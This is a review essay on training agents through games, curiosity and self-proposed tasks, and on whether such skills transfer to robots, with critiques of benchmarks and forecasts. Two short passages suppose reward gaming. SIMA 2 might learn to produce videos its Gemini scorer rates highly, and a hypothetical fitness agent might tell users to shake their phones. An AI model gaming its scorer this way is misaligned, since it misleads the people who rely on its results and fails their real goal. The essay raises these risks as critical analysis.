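Commercial games are much more complicated than Craftax. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), released in September, tests whether agents can improve by exploring such games on their own. It has ten Game Boy games in five series, including Pokémon, Zelda and Bomberman, with 50 short tasks in each, such as "Activate the switch using a bomb". An agent may explore only the first game of each series, without rewards, instructions or demonstrations. It is then tested on both games in each series, which shows whether anything it learned carries over to the second.

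Without any exploration, the best model tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. Models often failed to line themselves up with an object or press a button in time. These were small, fast models, so the score is a poor guide to what the strongest models could do.

The researchers then tried three methods of self-improvement with Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights that started at 40.7%. For the curiosity method, they trained separate agents to seek screens unlike any they had seen:

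$$i_t=1-\max_i\,\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_i)$$

where $z_t$ is a short random summary of the current screen, the $z_i$ are summaries of earlier ones, and sim measures how alike two summaries are. Each agent tended to learn one interesting route, such as the way to a new area. The researchers therefore trained several generations and withheld the reward for anything an earlier generation had found. Gemma then studied the most novel recordings and wrote a guide for itself.

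The guides raised its average from 40.7% to 41.5%, the equivalent of four tasks in 500. Results on individual games changed much more, in both directions. The success rate rose from 72% to 88% in Bomberman Pocket, which the agents hadn't explored, but fell by more than a quarter in the first Deja Vu game, where the player clicks on objects to solve a mystery. No method helped consistently, and planning with a learned world model lowered the overall average slightly because its predictions weren't accurate enough to be useful.

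Ashok and colleagues also assert that an agent can't clear games this complex through curiosity alone. That is plausible, but their comparison tests curiosity together with the written guides. It shows that novel recordings are hard to turn into useful advice, which is a somewhat different problem from failing to find anything new.

### Curious robots

A robot has even more reason to explore efficiently, and its camera picks up many random changes, such as flickering lights and moving shadows. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) argued that earlier curiosity methods either got stuck on randomness or needed too much experience for a robot. They instead rewarded the agent when several models disagreed. Because those models are neural networks, the agent can calculate how to change an action to increase the disagreement, without learning this by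 trial and error. A physical robot trained this way learned to interact with objects from scratch, with no external reward.

A robot that touches objects may still be far from doing anything useful with them. *Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared disagreement with a method called BEE on a robot arm at a desk with two drawers. People gave BEE only 50 pictures to direct it towards the smaller drawer, and it interacted with that drawer about ten times as often as the robot that followed disagreement alone. It was also 20% better at closing the drawer afterwards, though with only 20 attempts that is a difference of a few attempts at most.

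*ALAN* (2023) tested exploration with a robot arm in two toy kitchens, each about a metre wide, tall and deep. The arm explored six regions, including a cabinet, a fridge and a hanging pan. A vision system picked out these regions beforehand. This was a sensible shortcut, but it means *ALAN* didn't test whether the robot could find interesting objects by itself.

### Goals proposed by a language model

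Several newer systems, SIMA 2 among them, ask a language model what to try next. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, by Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to robot arms. Their system, RATs, controls a robot by writing short programs. Before it receives any tasks, it plays:

1. A language model looks at the scene, the skills learned so far and a record of past failures, and suggests several tasks.
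2. A formula picks the most promising one.
3. Other copies of the model write a program for the task, run it, check each step and try again after a failure.
4. If the task succeeds, the system saves the useful parts of the program as skills.

The formula multiplies novelty by a measure of suitable difficulty:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}}\times 4\bar r(1-\bar r)$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the robot has tried a skill on an object, and $\bar r$ is a cautious estimate of how often the required skills succeed. For a task with several objects or skills, the first factor is an average. A new combination whose skills succeed 90% of the time scores 1 × 0.36 = 0.36. One that the robot has tried three times, with a success rate of 50%, scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the robot practises that one.

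This preference for medium difficulty is also vulnerable to the noisy television problem. If the task is to toss a coin and get heads, the success rate stays near 50% however long the robot practises, so the difficulty term stays at its maximum. The robot eventually moves on only because the novelty term falls.

Zhang's group let RATs play 50 times in LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, then froze its skills and tested it on other tasks in the set. They compared this approach with random play and no play, using both a simpler program-writing agent and the full RATs system.

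| Play before the test | Simpler agent | Full RATs system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Random tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Tasks chosen by RATs | 32.3% | 44.3% |

Choosing tasks well beat choosing at random by 7.6 and 6.0 percentage points. But more than half of the total improvement, from 23.2% to 44.3%, came from the better system for carrying out tasks, which needed no play.

The skills also transferred to another simulator, where they raised the simpler agent's successes from 141 to 172 out of 350 attempts. On a physical robot, they raised its successes at picking up a cube and placing it in a bowl from 24 to 31 out of 80, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The physical robot also did no playing of its own, so the experiment avoided the problem of resetting the table after 50 rounds of play.

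Whether this counts as intrinsic motivation depends on which part of the system one examines. Aubret and colleagues adopt a definition that requires the agent's interest to come from comparing pieces of information, regardless of what they mean. The formula in RATs fits this definition quite well, since it uses only the robot's own record of attempts and successes. The suggestions don't, because they depend heavily on what drawers and bowls mean to the people whose writing trained the model. Models also judge whether an attempt succeeded. The full title of another system, OMNI, makes this dependence on human meaning explicit: *Open-endedness via Models of Human Notions of Interestingness*.

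So RATs combines human judgement about what is worth trying with its own measure of what it still needs to practise. The comparison with random play doesn't separate the two contributions. Showing how much the formula adds would require a test in which the robot picked at random from the language model's suggestions.

A pretrained model's judgement can also be wrong. In one method tested in *GameBoyWorlds*, Gemma proposed its own tasks, attempted them, judged whether it had succeeded and trained on the attempts it approved. Its average success rate fell from 40.7% to 22.6%, and in Pokémon Red from 38.8% to 8.2%. *GameBoyWorlds* suggests that Gemma often mistook failures for successes. RATs may have avoided this partly because it checks each step and withdraws skills that keep failing, whereas the effects of bad examples are hard to remove once a network has trained on them.

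For a household robot, human ideas of what is interesting are mostly an advantage, since its owner would rather it practised with cupboards than watched the curtains move. These ideas are less useful in places that people have written little about. Ashok and colleagues ran an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, with no curiosity reward, on Pokémon Red and on Pokémon Brown, a little-documented game made by fans. In Pokémon Red, the agent planned from the first screen to trigger a scene it already knew about, and soon had its first Pokémon. In Pokémon Brown, the player has to walk south to the next town to get one. The agent wandered in and out of houses, did not try to leave the starting town in its first 100 steps, and then got stuck in a loop.

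## Whether skills trained in games carry over to robots

An agent trained in games can move to settings that are less and less like them, but each step has less evidence about whether its skills carry over. The agent can play a new game with the same keyboard and mouse, explore a generated photorealistic world, control a robot arm in a simulator, or control a physical robot. The rules and graphics change first, then the agent's body and commands, and finally the physics, which is real instead of programmed.

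### New games

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, tested the first of these steps. SIMA 2 plays three-dimensional games as a person would, by watching the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's internal data. It trained in seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research environments:

1. **Imitation.** The team fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini model, on recordings of people playing. In some recordings one person gave instructions while another played, so each instruction came before the actions it led to.
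2. **Reasoning.** A larger Gemini model added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of recordings, and SIMA 2 trained on those too.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The agent practised tasks that each had a saved starting point, an instruction and a way to check the result, such as a program that reads text on the screen.

In these training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its 2024 predecessor, SIMA 1, and almost as often as experienced players. Without the extra training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, so knowing a lot about games from text and pictures was far from enough to play them. Newer models have since mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those games pause until the player moves, while SIMA 2 has to act quickly.

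The team measured generalisation in two games that it had kept out of training: ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft, with 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, compared with two for SIMA 1. It tried each kind from 15 starting configurations, so it did not necessarily succeed in 52% of its attempts.

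For comparison, the team recruited people who knew other video games but had never played these two. On their first attempts, they succeeded at roughly 19% of 16 sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 sampled ASKA tasks. By this measure the agent is close to a human beginner, but the team had to use first attempts because players understood a game after two or three tasks. People more often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly.

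Neither Minecraft nor ASKA was completely unfamiliar. People have written a great deal about Minecraft, and the team chose it partly to test whether Gemini's knowledge of the game would help. ASKA came out in 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained much less about it, but it is a Viking survival game like Valheim, one of the training games. *The Gunk*, a story-driven game about cleaning up a planet with a suction tool, was less similar to the training games. SIMA 2 got through its first 15 to 20 minutes, including using the new tool, with a person giving it instructions along the way. This demonstration is encouraging, but the team did not report a success rate for it.

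The model lost some of its other skills by learning to play. The table compares its scores with those of a Gemini model that had not trained on the games.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are relative losses, so a model that had scored 80% in mathematics would drop to about 68%. The team describes them as modest, and they are much smaller than the losses in some robot models trained only on actions, which almost completely lose the ability to converse. But losing almost a fifth of a science score still matters, especially since the team had mixed in the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on during fine-tuning to prevent forgetting.

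### Practising without human tasks

SIMA 2 also improved in ASKA without human demonstrations from the game. One Gemini model proposed tasks that seemed achievable from the current state, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100 based on the video. A score of 50 counted as success. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts.

The agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. This result is weakened by the use of Gemini's scores as both the training signal and the final measure. An agent trained this way may learn to produce videos that Gemini scores highly, even if it hasn't done the tasks well. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human judgements on a small set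 of recordings, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Gemma's mistaken self-assessments had made it much worse.

A second test depended less on the scorer. After the agent had practised on tasks that Gemini invented, people instructed it to progress through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

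This may be the part of SIMA 2 most relevant to robots. A kitchen provides no score for a robot to learn from, but a model that could reliably judge from video whether the robot had wiped the table would supply one. SIMA 2's keyboard skills are less obviously useful to a robot.

### Worlds that look real

The SIMA team then tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic streets and landscapes made with Genie 3, a DeepMind world model that generates an interactive scene from a description or a picture. SIMA 2 could often find its way to a named object in these scenes, although it had trained only in games and research environments. These first tests were qualitative, so there is no success rate.

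The team then repeated the self-improvement procedure in generated city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Gemini's scores for the agent rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where the agent had not practised. Practice in one kind of generated scene therefore seems to have helped in another, though the reservation about Gemini's double role applies here too.

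Genie 3 changes what SIMA 2 sees, but the agent still acts by pressing keys and moving a mouse, and a neural network generates the results. If that network shows a person walking through a bush without slowing down, the agent will learn to ignore bushes.

The team didn't use a robot, but suggests that an agent like this might eventually control one by keyboard and mouse. That is quite plausible for a machine that only has to drive forwards and turn, but most games have no equivalent of an arm with several joints and a gripper. Realistic graphics also don't remove the physical differences between a game and the real world. In the Physical Atari experiments, differences between two copies of the same robot were enough to lower scores.

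### Games as preparation for a robot arm

Most researchers who use game data for robot arms don't expect the skills to work directly on the robot, because a robot's commands differ so much from a player's. They train a model on games to get better starting weights, then fine-tune it on robot demonstrations. In this work, skills carry over if the robot learns its task better than it would have without the game data.

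In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested whether skills trained in games carry over to robots, using a vision-language model with 1 billion weights. Game data evidently takes much less work to collect than robot data. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games and applications within a month, and the model trained on 259 of those hours. The Droid collection of robot recordings, which the group describes as comparable in size, took 50 people at 13 institutions a year.

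The group added 1,055 hours of gameplay from YouTube, which comes without a record of the player's actions. As OpenAI had done for Minecraft with VPT, it trained a network to infer them from the video, this time across many games. The network minimises

$$-\log P_\theta(a_t\mid o_{1:t+\tau},\,a_{1:t-1})$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $o$ the screens and $\tau$ the distance that the network can look ahead. Looking ahead matters because a key press has no visible effect until afterwards. With $\tau=0$, the network inferred keyboard actions with 39% accuracy. With 100 milliseconds, accuracy rose to 73%.

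Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for several robot tests. LIBERO and Meta-World simulate robot arms, CANVAS simulates navigation, and the SO101 is a cheap physical arm. The table gives success rates.

| Test | No game data | 259 hours of human play | With YouTube videos as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Meta-World | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| CANVAS | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
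| SO101 | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The paper's summary reports 1,300 hours of data, 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS in one sentence, but no single version of the model achieved both scores. The version trained only on the human recordings scored 96.6% on LIBERO, and adding four times as much video lowered that score. On CANVAS, only the version with the extra video improved.

The group suggests that handling objects requires precise examples, while navigation benefits more from variety. That may be right, but noisy labels are another obvious possible cause. The labelling network's keyboard accuracy was 48% on Battlefield 6, a game it hadn't trained on, and 28% on a less familiar kind of game. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) later tested the network's public version on six games in 50-millisecond intervals. Its predictions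 exactly matched the recorded keyboard events in 16% of the intervals where either contained one. Counting intervals where both were empty as correct raised the figure to 70%, so a labeller can look accurate mostly because players press nothing new in most intervals.

Chance could also account for some of the CANVAS result. The largest gains came when the robot received misleading instructions. In a simulated orchard, for example, the success rate rose from 53.3% to 86.7%. If each condition had 15 attempts, which would fit those percentages, the gain was five more successes.

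The physical trial was small, with 30 attempts per model. The arm had to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box, after training on 208 demonstrations of that task. The success rates of 70% and 80% correspond to 21 and 24 successes. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would have required roughly 290 attempts per model. The trial shows that a model pretrained on games can control a real arm, but it provides very little evidence about whether the games helped.

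### The same test from a stronger start

The LIBERO gain of 11.8 percentage points is much harder to dismiss, but it came almost entirely from Long, a suite of ten tasks that each combine several actions. The other three suites, also with ten tasks each, vary where a bowl stands (Spatial), which grocery goes into a basket (Object) and what the robot should do (Goal). The model without game data scored only 54.2% on Long. It had never trained on actions before fine-tuning, so the game data may have helped simply by providing earlier training on actions.

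A fairer test of what games add would start from a model that already knows how to control a robot. Shan and colleagues did this with InternVLA-A1.5, using 223 hours of human play from the D2E collection. For each moment in a recording, the model sees up to one second of history and makes two predictions about the next second:

1. It predicts the player's key presses and mouse movements.
2. It helps a frozen video model reconstruct the frames that follow.

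During training, the model received the correct earlier key presses when predicting each new one. The researchers hid these key presses from the part that predicts video, because it could otherwise have learned to rely on future actions that would be unavailable when controlling a robot. They never translated key presses into arm movements. After the game training, they restored the model's original robot controls and fine-tuned it separately for each suite. They fine-tuned a copy without game training in the same way.

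Each version made 500 attempts per suite. The table sets the results beside those of D2E, using its version trained on human play.

| Suite | InternVLA without games | With games | Change | D2E without games | With games | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83.4% | 92.6% | +9.2 | 94.4% | 95.8% | +1.4 |
| Object | 92.0% | 98.8% | +6.8 | 97.0% | 98.4% | +1.4 |
| Goal | 88.4% | 88.6% | +0.2 | 93.6% | 98.6% | +5.0 |
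| Long | 79.8% | 82.2% | +2.4 | 54.2% | 93.6% | +39.4 |
| Average | 85.9% | 90.6% | +4.7 | 84.8% | 96.6% | +11.8 |

The average rose in both studies, but the gains came from different parts of the benchmark. Long rose by 39.4 points in one study and 2.4 in the other, even though the second study used recordings from the first. If playing games taught a specific ability that robots need, such as carrying out a long sequence of actions, we would expect Long to improve substantially in both. The two models and training methods differ a lot, so these results don't refute the idea of a shared skill, but they make it hard to say what that skill would be.

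In the newer study, performance improved on 24 of the 40 tasks, got worse on ten and stayed the same on six. Successes at putting two mugs on two plates rose from 14 in 50 attempts to 30, while successes at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24. Both are Long tasks that involve moving two objects.

The total difference of 93 successes in 2,000 attempts is too large to attribute to luck in the attempts. But the researchers trained each version only once per suite, and two training runs with the same data and different random settings can produce policies with different strengths. That might explain the swings of 16 and 18 successes in opposite directions. The version with games also had 12,400 extra training updates, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the effect of the games from the effect of more training. A third version with the same number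 of extra updates on ordinary video or robot recordings would help to separate the two effects.

I therefore read "carrying over" rather narrowly in these studies, especially given the fine-tuning data. The four LIBERO suites supply 1,693 demonstrations for 40 tasks, or about 42 per task. Neither study tested a game-trained model on a robot task without demonstrations.

### Eight minutes with a four-legged robot

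General Intuition makes the boldest claim about a physical robot. The New York company grew out of Medal, a platform where players share clips of their games. The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) explains that these clips record which button the player pressed and when, so the company, unlike D2E with its YouTube footage, doesn't have to guess actions from video.

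*General Intuition* (Blasting News, 2026), citing TechCrunch, describes an agent that played a Fortnite-like game for more than 100 hours. The same underlying model then steered a four-legged robot after fine-tuning on eight minutes of data from the physical setting. According to Silicon Canals, the robot used only a front camera, in an office where people walked through and objects appeared in its way.

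Eight minutes is very little. DreamZero needed 30 minutes to adapt to another robot, even after extensive training on robot data, though the tasks aren't comparable. Robots of this kind usually come with a controller that handles balance and leg movements, so the model may only have had to choose a direction and speed, much as a player does with a few keys. Avoiding a colleague in a corridor is also somewhat like avoiding an obstacle in a shooter. Grasping a cup would be a much harder test of whether skills learned in games carry over to robots.

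General Intuition doesn't appear to have published a technical account of the robot trials. Blasting News describes the results as internal tests without independent benchmarks. To judge the results, an outsider would need to know how many runs the robot made, how often it hit something or needed help, and how the same model without game training performed after the same eight minutes. The last comparison is needed to tell how much the games contributed, even if the robot made no mistakes.

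Investors have been less demanding. Takahashi (2026), in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models*, reported a new funding round in September, three months after one that valued the company at $2.3 billion. The company had also begun to make its models available, which should eventually let others test them. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition was fairly cautious at a conference in Helsinki, saying that AI for physical tasks was still at an early stage, according to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*. ETN also reported that simulation has limits and that robots still have difficulty handling objects.

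### Simulators built for the robot

Engineers have a more direct way to train a robot cheaply. They build a simulation of that robot, with its joints, motors and cameras, and train the policy there. No simulation matches reality exactly, so they also vary it on purpose, a technique known as domain randomisation. Training then looks for the policy that does best on average over the variations:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[R(\pi_\theta,\xi)\right]$$

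Here $\xi$ is one version of the simulated world, $p(\xi)$ is the range of versions the engineers chose, and $R$ is the reward that the policy $\pi_\theta$ earns in that version.

Some variations concern physics, such as friction, weight, motor strength and delay. Suppose a two-fingered gripper has to lift a cup of 0.3 kilograms. With mass $m$, gravity $g$ and friction coefficient $\mu$, each finger must press with a force of at least

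$$N=\frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

At a friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot must press with at least 2.9 newtons to hold the cup. If every simulated cup has this friction and the robot is rewarded for saving energy, it will learn to press barely harder than that. A real cup with a coefficient of 0.4 needs 3.7 newtons, so it slips. If the simulated coefficient varies between 0.3 and 0.7, the robot must learn to press with at least 4.9 newtons to never drop a cup, which is enough to hold the real one.

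The range can be too wide. If it included a friction coefficient of 0.1, the same policy would have to press with 14.7 newtons and might crush a paper cup. A policy with memory can instead start gently and tighten its grip when the cup begins to slip. AdA learned this kind of adaptation in XLand, but a robot simulator varies things that the robot will actually encounter.

Engineers also vary the simulation's appearance, because if every simulated cup is red, the network may learn to reach for anything red. They change colours, textures, lighting and camera position until shape is the only reliable clue. With enough variety, the network may respond to a real kitchen as if it were another version of the simulation.

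FetchMan, a recent example on a humanoid robot, used more than 150,000 simulated scenes. The physical robot then succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts in real scenes it had not seen before. A failure rate of more than one in four is still too high for most homes, but none of the game-based projects has yet matched this measured result on hardware in unfamiliar surroundings.

FetchMan shows that virtual worlds can train robots, but it doesn't show that video games can, because a commercial game lacks most of what makes a robot simulator useful. In many games, a player picks up a cup by standing near it and pressing a key, and the game attaches the cup to the character's hand without simulating grip force. The character's body also differs from the robot's, and the camera is placed wherever suited the game's designers. Researchers usually can't change friction or motor delay inside a commercial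 game. Many such games also don't give researchers access to their internal state, which is why the SIMA team had to check whether tasks were complete by reading text on the screen.

Training in games and training in robot simulators share the practical advantages that made Atari attractive. Unlike robot simulators, games also have millions of players who already produce recordings of purposeful behaviour. A model trained on these recordings could help decide where a robot goes and what it does next, while a policy trained in a randomised simulator controls its legs and fingers. General Intuition's robot may already work roughly this way. A convincing test would keep the lower-level controller fixed and change only whether the higher-level model had trained on games.

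## What researchers expect and what their forecasts rest on

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they concede that agents trained in simulators "did not leap the gap" to reality. They attribute this to the difference between simulated problems, which were closed and had one precise reward, and real problems, which are open-ended and seem to have many vague ones.

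They want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience that lasts for years, with rewards measured in the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network would turn measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. In simplified notation,

$$r_t=R_\phi(x_t,u_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the measurements, $u_t$ is what the user has asked for, and $\phi$ is the weights of the reward network. The agent learns to increase $r$, and the user's satisfaction slowly corrects $\phi$. If the agent found that it could raise the step count by telling people to shake their phones, their complaints should eventually change the reward.

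The proposal would give a household robot a score to learn from, but the paper reports no test of it. The paper's main evidence is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. However, a computer can check a formal proof exactly, so AlphaProof had the kind of precise reward that Silver and Sutton say the real world lacks.

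### Sutton's case against language models

A footnote in the same paper includes in-context adaptation as a form of trial-and-error learning. Sutton has since used a stricter definition, objecting that a language model's "weights never change" while people use it. He said this in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast with his former student Khurram Javed. GPT-6 Astra worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to its weights, so it learned from experience under the footnote's definition but not under the stricter one.

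Sutton had made a broader claim in a 2025 podcast interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*. He said that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that models abandon a failing approach in the middle of a mathematics problem. Astra has since written a program to compare its predictions about a game with the results, so the broad claim now looks wrong, though the narrower complaint about weights still holds.

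In the Sequoia podcast, Sutton also said that the field has no instances of a system that learns a model and then plans with it, but EfficientZero does this in Atari and V-JEPA 2-AC does it with a robot arm. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the agent discovered itself, which is much easier to defend. For example, people had to write Dreamer 4's list of 25 steps for getting a diamond.

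Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His cure begins by giving every weight its own step size:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\alpha_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}$$

The network learns both the weights and the values of $\alpha_i$. Most of these values should become tiny, so that a new example changes only a few weights. A tiny $\alpha_i$ has much the same effect as a stiff spring in EWC, but the network learns it, whereas EWC sets the stiffness with a separate calculation at the end of a task. The second ingredient is continual backpropagation, which keeps adding new random units.

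Sutton hopes to combine the two within "the next couple years". The published tests of continual backpropagation don't show that it prevents forgetting, so preventing it depends mostly on the step sizes, and Sutton cited no large-scale result for those. Javed added that developers couldn't apply the method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. He expects results to get worse before they get better.

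The pair also want a mind with a trillion weights to run on 20 watts in five to ten years. Sutton argues that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, a gain of about 100 times in ten years, so a version that runs on 2,000 watts today would be enough. Over five years the gain is only about ten times, so today's version would have to run on 200 watts.

Sutton and Javed both reject synthetic data, which is training data generated by a program, and Sutton calls it "a big mistake". They argue from the big world hypothesis that any simulator is tiny compared with reality. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to keep repairing those simulators after comparing them with real roads. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it. His answer is a good argument that simulators need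 a lot of human labour, but it doesn't show that simulation fails, because engineers can use one repaired simulator to train a million cars.

### Carmack's doubt about his own side

John Carmack, whose company built the Physical Atari robot, also thinks agents should learn from interaction. He describes a language model as able to "know everything without learning anything". Unlike Sutton, Carmack named a result that would count against his approach. In *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), he asked whether a language model could learn to perform well in an environment absent from its training data, and wrote that success would be an important lesson "even if grotesquely inefficient".

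Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result came close to this, if the games really were unfamiliar to it. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test Carmack's second requirement, that an agent master one game, spend millions of steps on others, then return to the first and quickly play as well as before. According to his notes, today's agents play almost randomly when they return, although they relearn the game faster than they first learned it.

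Sutton favors agents that learn from each moment once and store nothing. Carmack doubts such an agent could learn varied tasks over days of training, and points out that a computer can keep terabytes of past observations.

### LeCun and the need for a world model

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants machines to learn how the world works mostly by watching it. He proposed the JEPA design behind V-JEPA 2. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

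The robot results from V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA support the positive half of this view quite well. The negative half has held up less well, because a language model can apparently build a world model when a task needs one. Marcus (2026) has campaigned for explicit, symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* he finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds and uses them. He also says that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust this ability is, and he expects plenty of problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

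A symbolic model of a grid puzzle is also very different from a model of how flour shifts inside a bag. LeCun could be right about robots even if he is wrong about office work.

### Whether pretrained models will absorb the rest

The opposing view is that a large pretrained model will acquire all four abilities with enough reinforcement learning, without a new design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people may look back on the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

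Current models already do self-supervised learning in pre-training and few-shot learning in context. They handle some computer work well, but not all of it. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests complete multi-step workflows.

Continual learning is more doubtful, and two long game runs show why. In one, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the model finished the game with 3,336 tool calls, at a list price of $571. The game stayed paused while the model chose each move, and the model received the character's position as well as screenshots. The run is therefore a good demonstration of planning without time pressure.

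Vals AI, a testing company, ran GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft for 141 hours. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra got further than any earlier AI system. Then an exploding creature destroyed the chest that held its best equipment and the bed that set its restart point, and for several hours Astra did almost nothing except farm potatoes. Its notes show some learning during the run, including a correction that a tall green thing was sugar cane and not one of the creatures, but the notes didn't help it start progressing again. A single run with one very unlucky event can't show whether changing the model's weights would have helped.

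Patel summarizes the argument that continual learning is the main missing piece. If a model can't learn on the job, making it larger won't fix that, and it will need a new architecture. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* answers that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes. The office assistant with a file of notes is one such system. Javed mentions an intermediate case, the programming tool Cursor, which updates the weights of its autocomplete model using data pooled from many users. He accepts this as continual learning but thinks it is wasteful, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

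These positions are closer than they sound. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he expects language models to reach AGI first and then to build successors "based on Richard's vision". Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle. He objects because researchers who started that way in the past became attached to the approach and lost to methods that scaled better. One could accept that history and still think a pretrained model is an efficient place to start.

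### What earlier forecasts inferred from games

Forecasts about games have missed in both directions. In a 2016 survey, researchers estimated when AI could beat professional testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. DeepMind announced Agent57 four years later, and Grace (2020) judged in *Atari early* that the system had probably met this condition sooner than the survey had suggested.

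Forecasters overestimated progress on Montezuma's Revenge. On Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge*, the median forecast for the January 2022 record among systems without built-in knowledge of the game was about 81,000 points. The actual record was 43,800. On Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), which covered the same record for February 2023, the median was 1.08 million, and forecasters gave a 39% chance to a score above 1.5 million. The record was 43,791, so it had not risen since January 2022. Only 35 to 42 people took part in each question, but the second median was about 25 times the actual record. One plausible reason is that researchers had lost interest in the game, which is a risk for any forecast tied to a benchmark.

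In 2021, a commenter on an online forum extrapolated from games to general ability, calling DeepMind's XLand agents the "GPT-1" of goal-directed AGI. GPT-1 was OpenAI's first GPT language model and rather weak, while GPT-3, two models later, could do many tasks from a few examples. The commenter predicted that two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more computation would produce the equivalent of GPT-3 for agents.

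One such paper, on AdA, did follow, but all its tasks were set in XLand. The agents that now work across many games and programs, such as SIMA 2 and Astra, were developed from language models. So the commenter was right to expect broadly capable agents before long, but wrong about their origin. Another commenter had objected that XLand's laws of physics never changed, so the agents hadn't shown that they could learn new ones. DeepMind had itself found a small example of this problem when its agents, which had trained only in worlds without inescapable holes, walked into a chasm and got stuck.

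Agents with higher Atari scores can be less ready to control a robot in the physical world. Carmack reports that older Atari agents cope fairly well when their actions take effect late, but that many of the newer high-performance ones "fall apart". The newer agents' prediction models treat every action as taking effect immediately, as in a board game. Giving the model a matching queue of delayed actions recovers much of the performance, though he regards that as avoiding the problem.

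### An Atari game inside a forecast of general AI

The best-known public forecast of general AI still has an Atari game in it. The Metaculus question about the first "weakly general" system began in 2020 under a grander title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. In that version, a single unified system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which means that judges can't reliably tell it from a person in conversation
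- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which turn on what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

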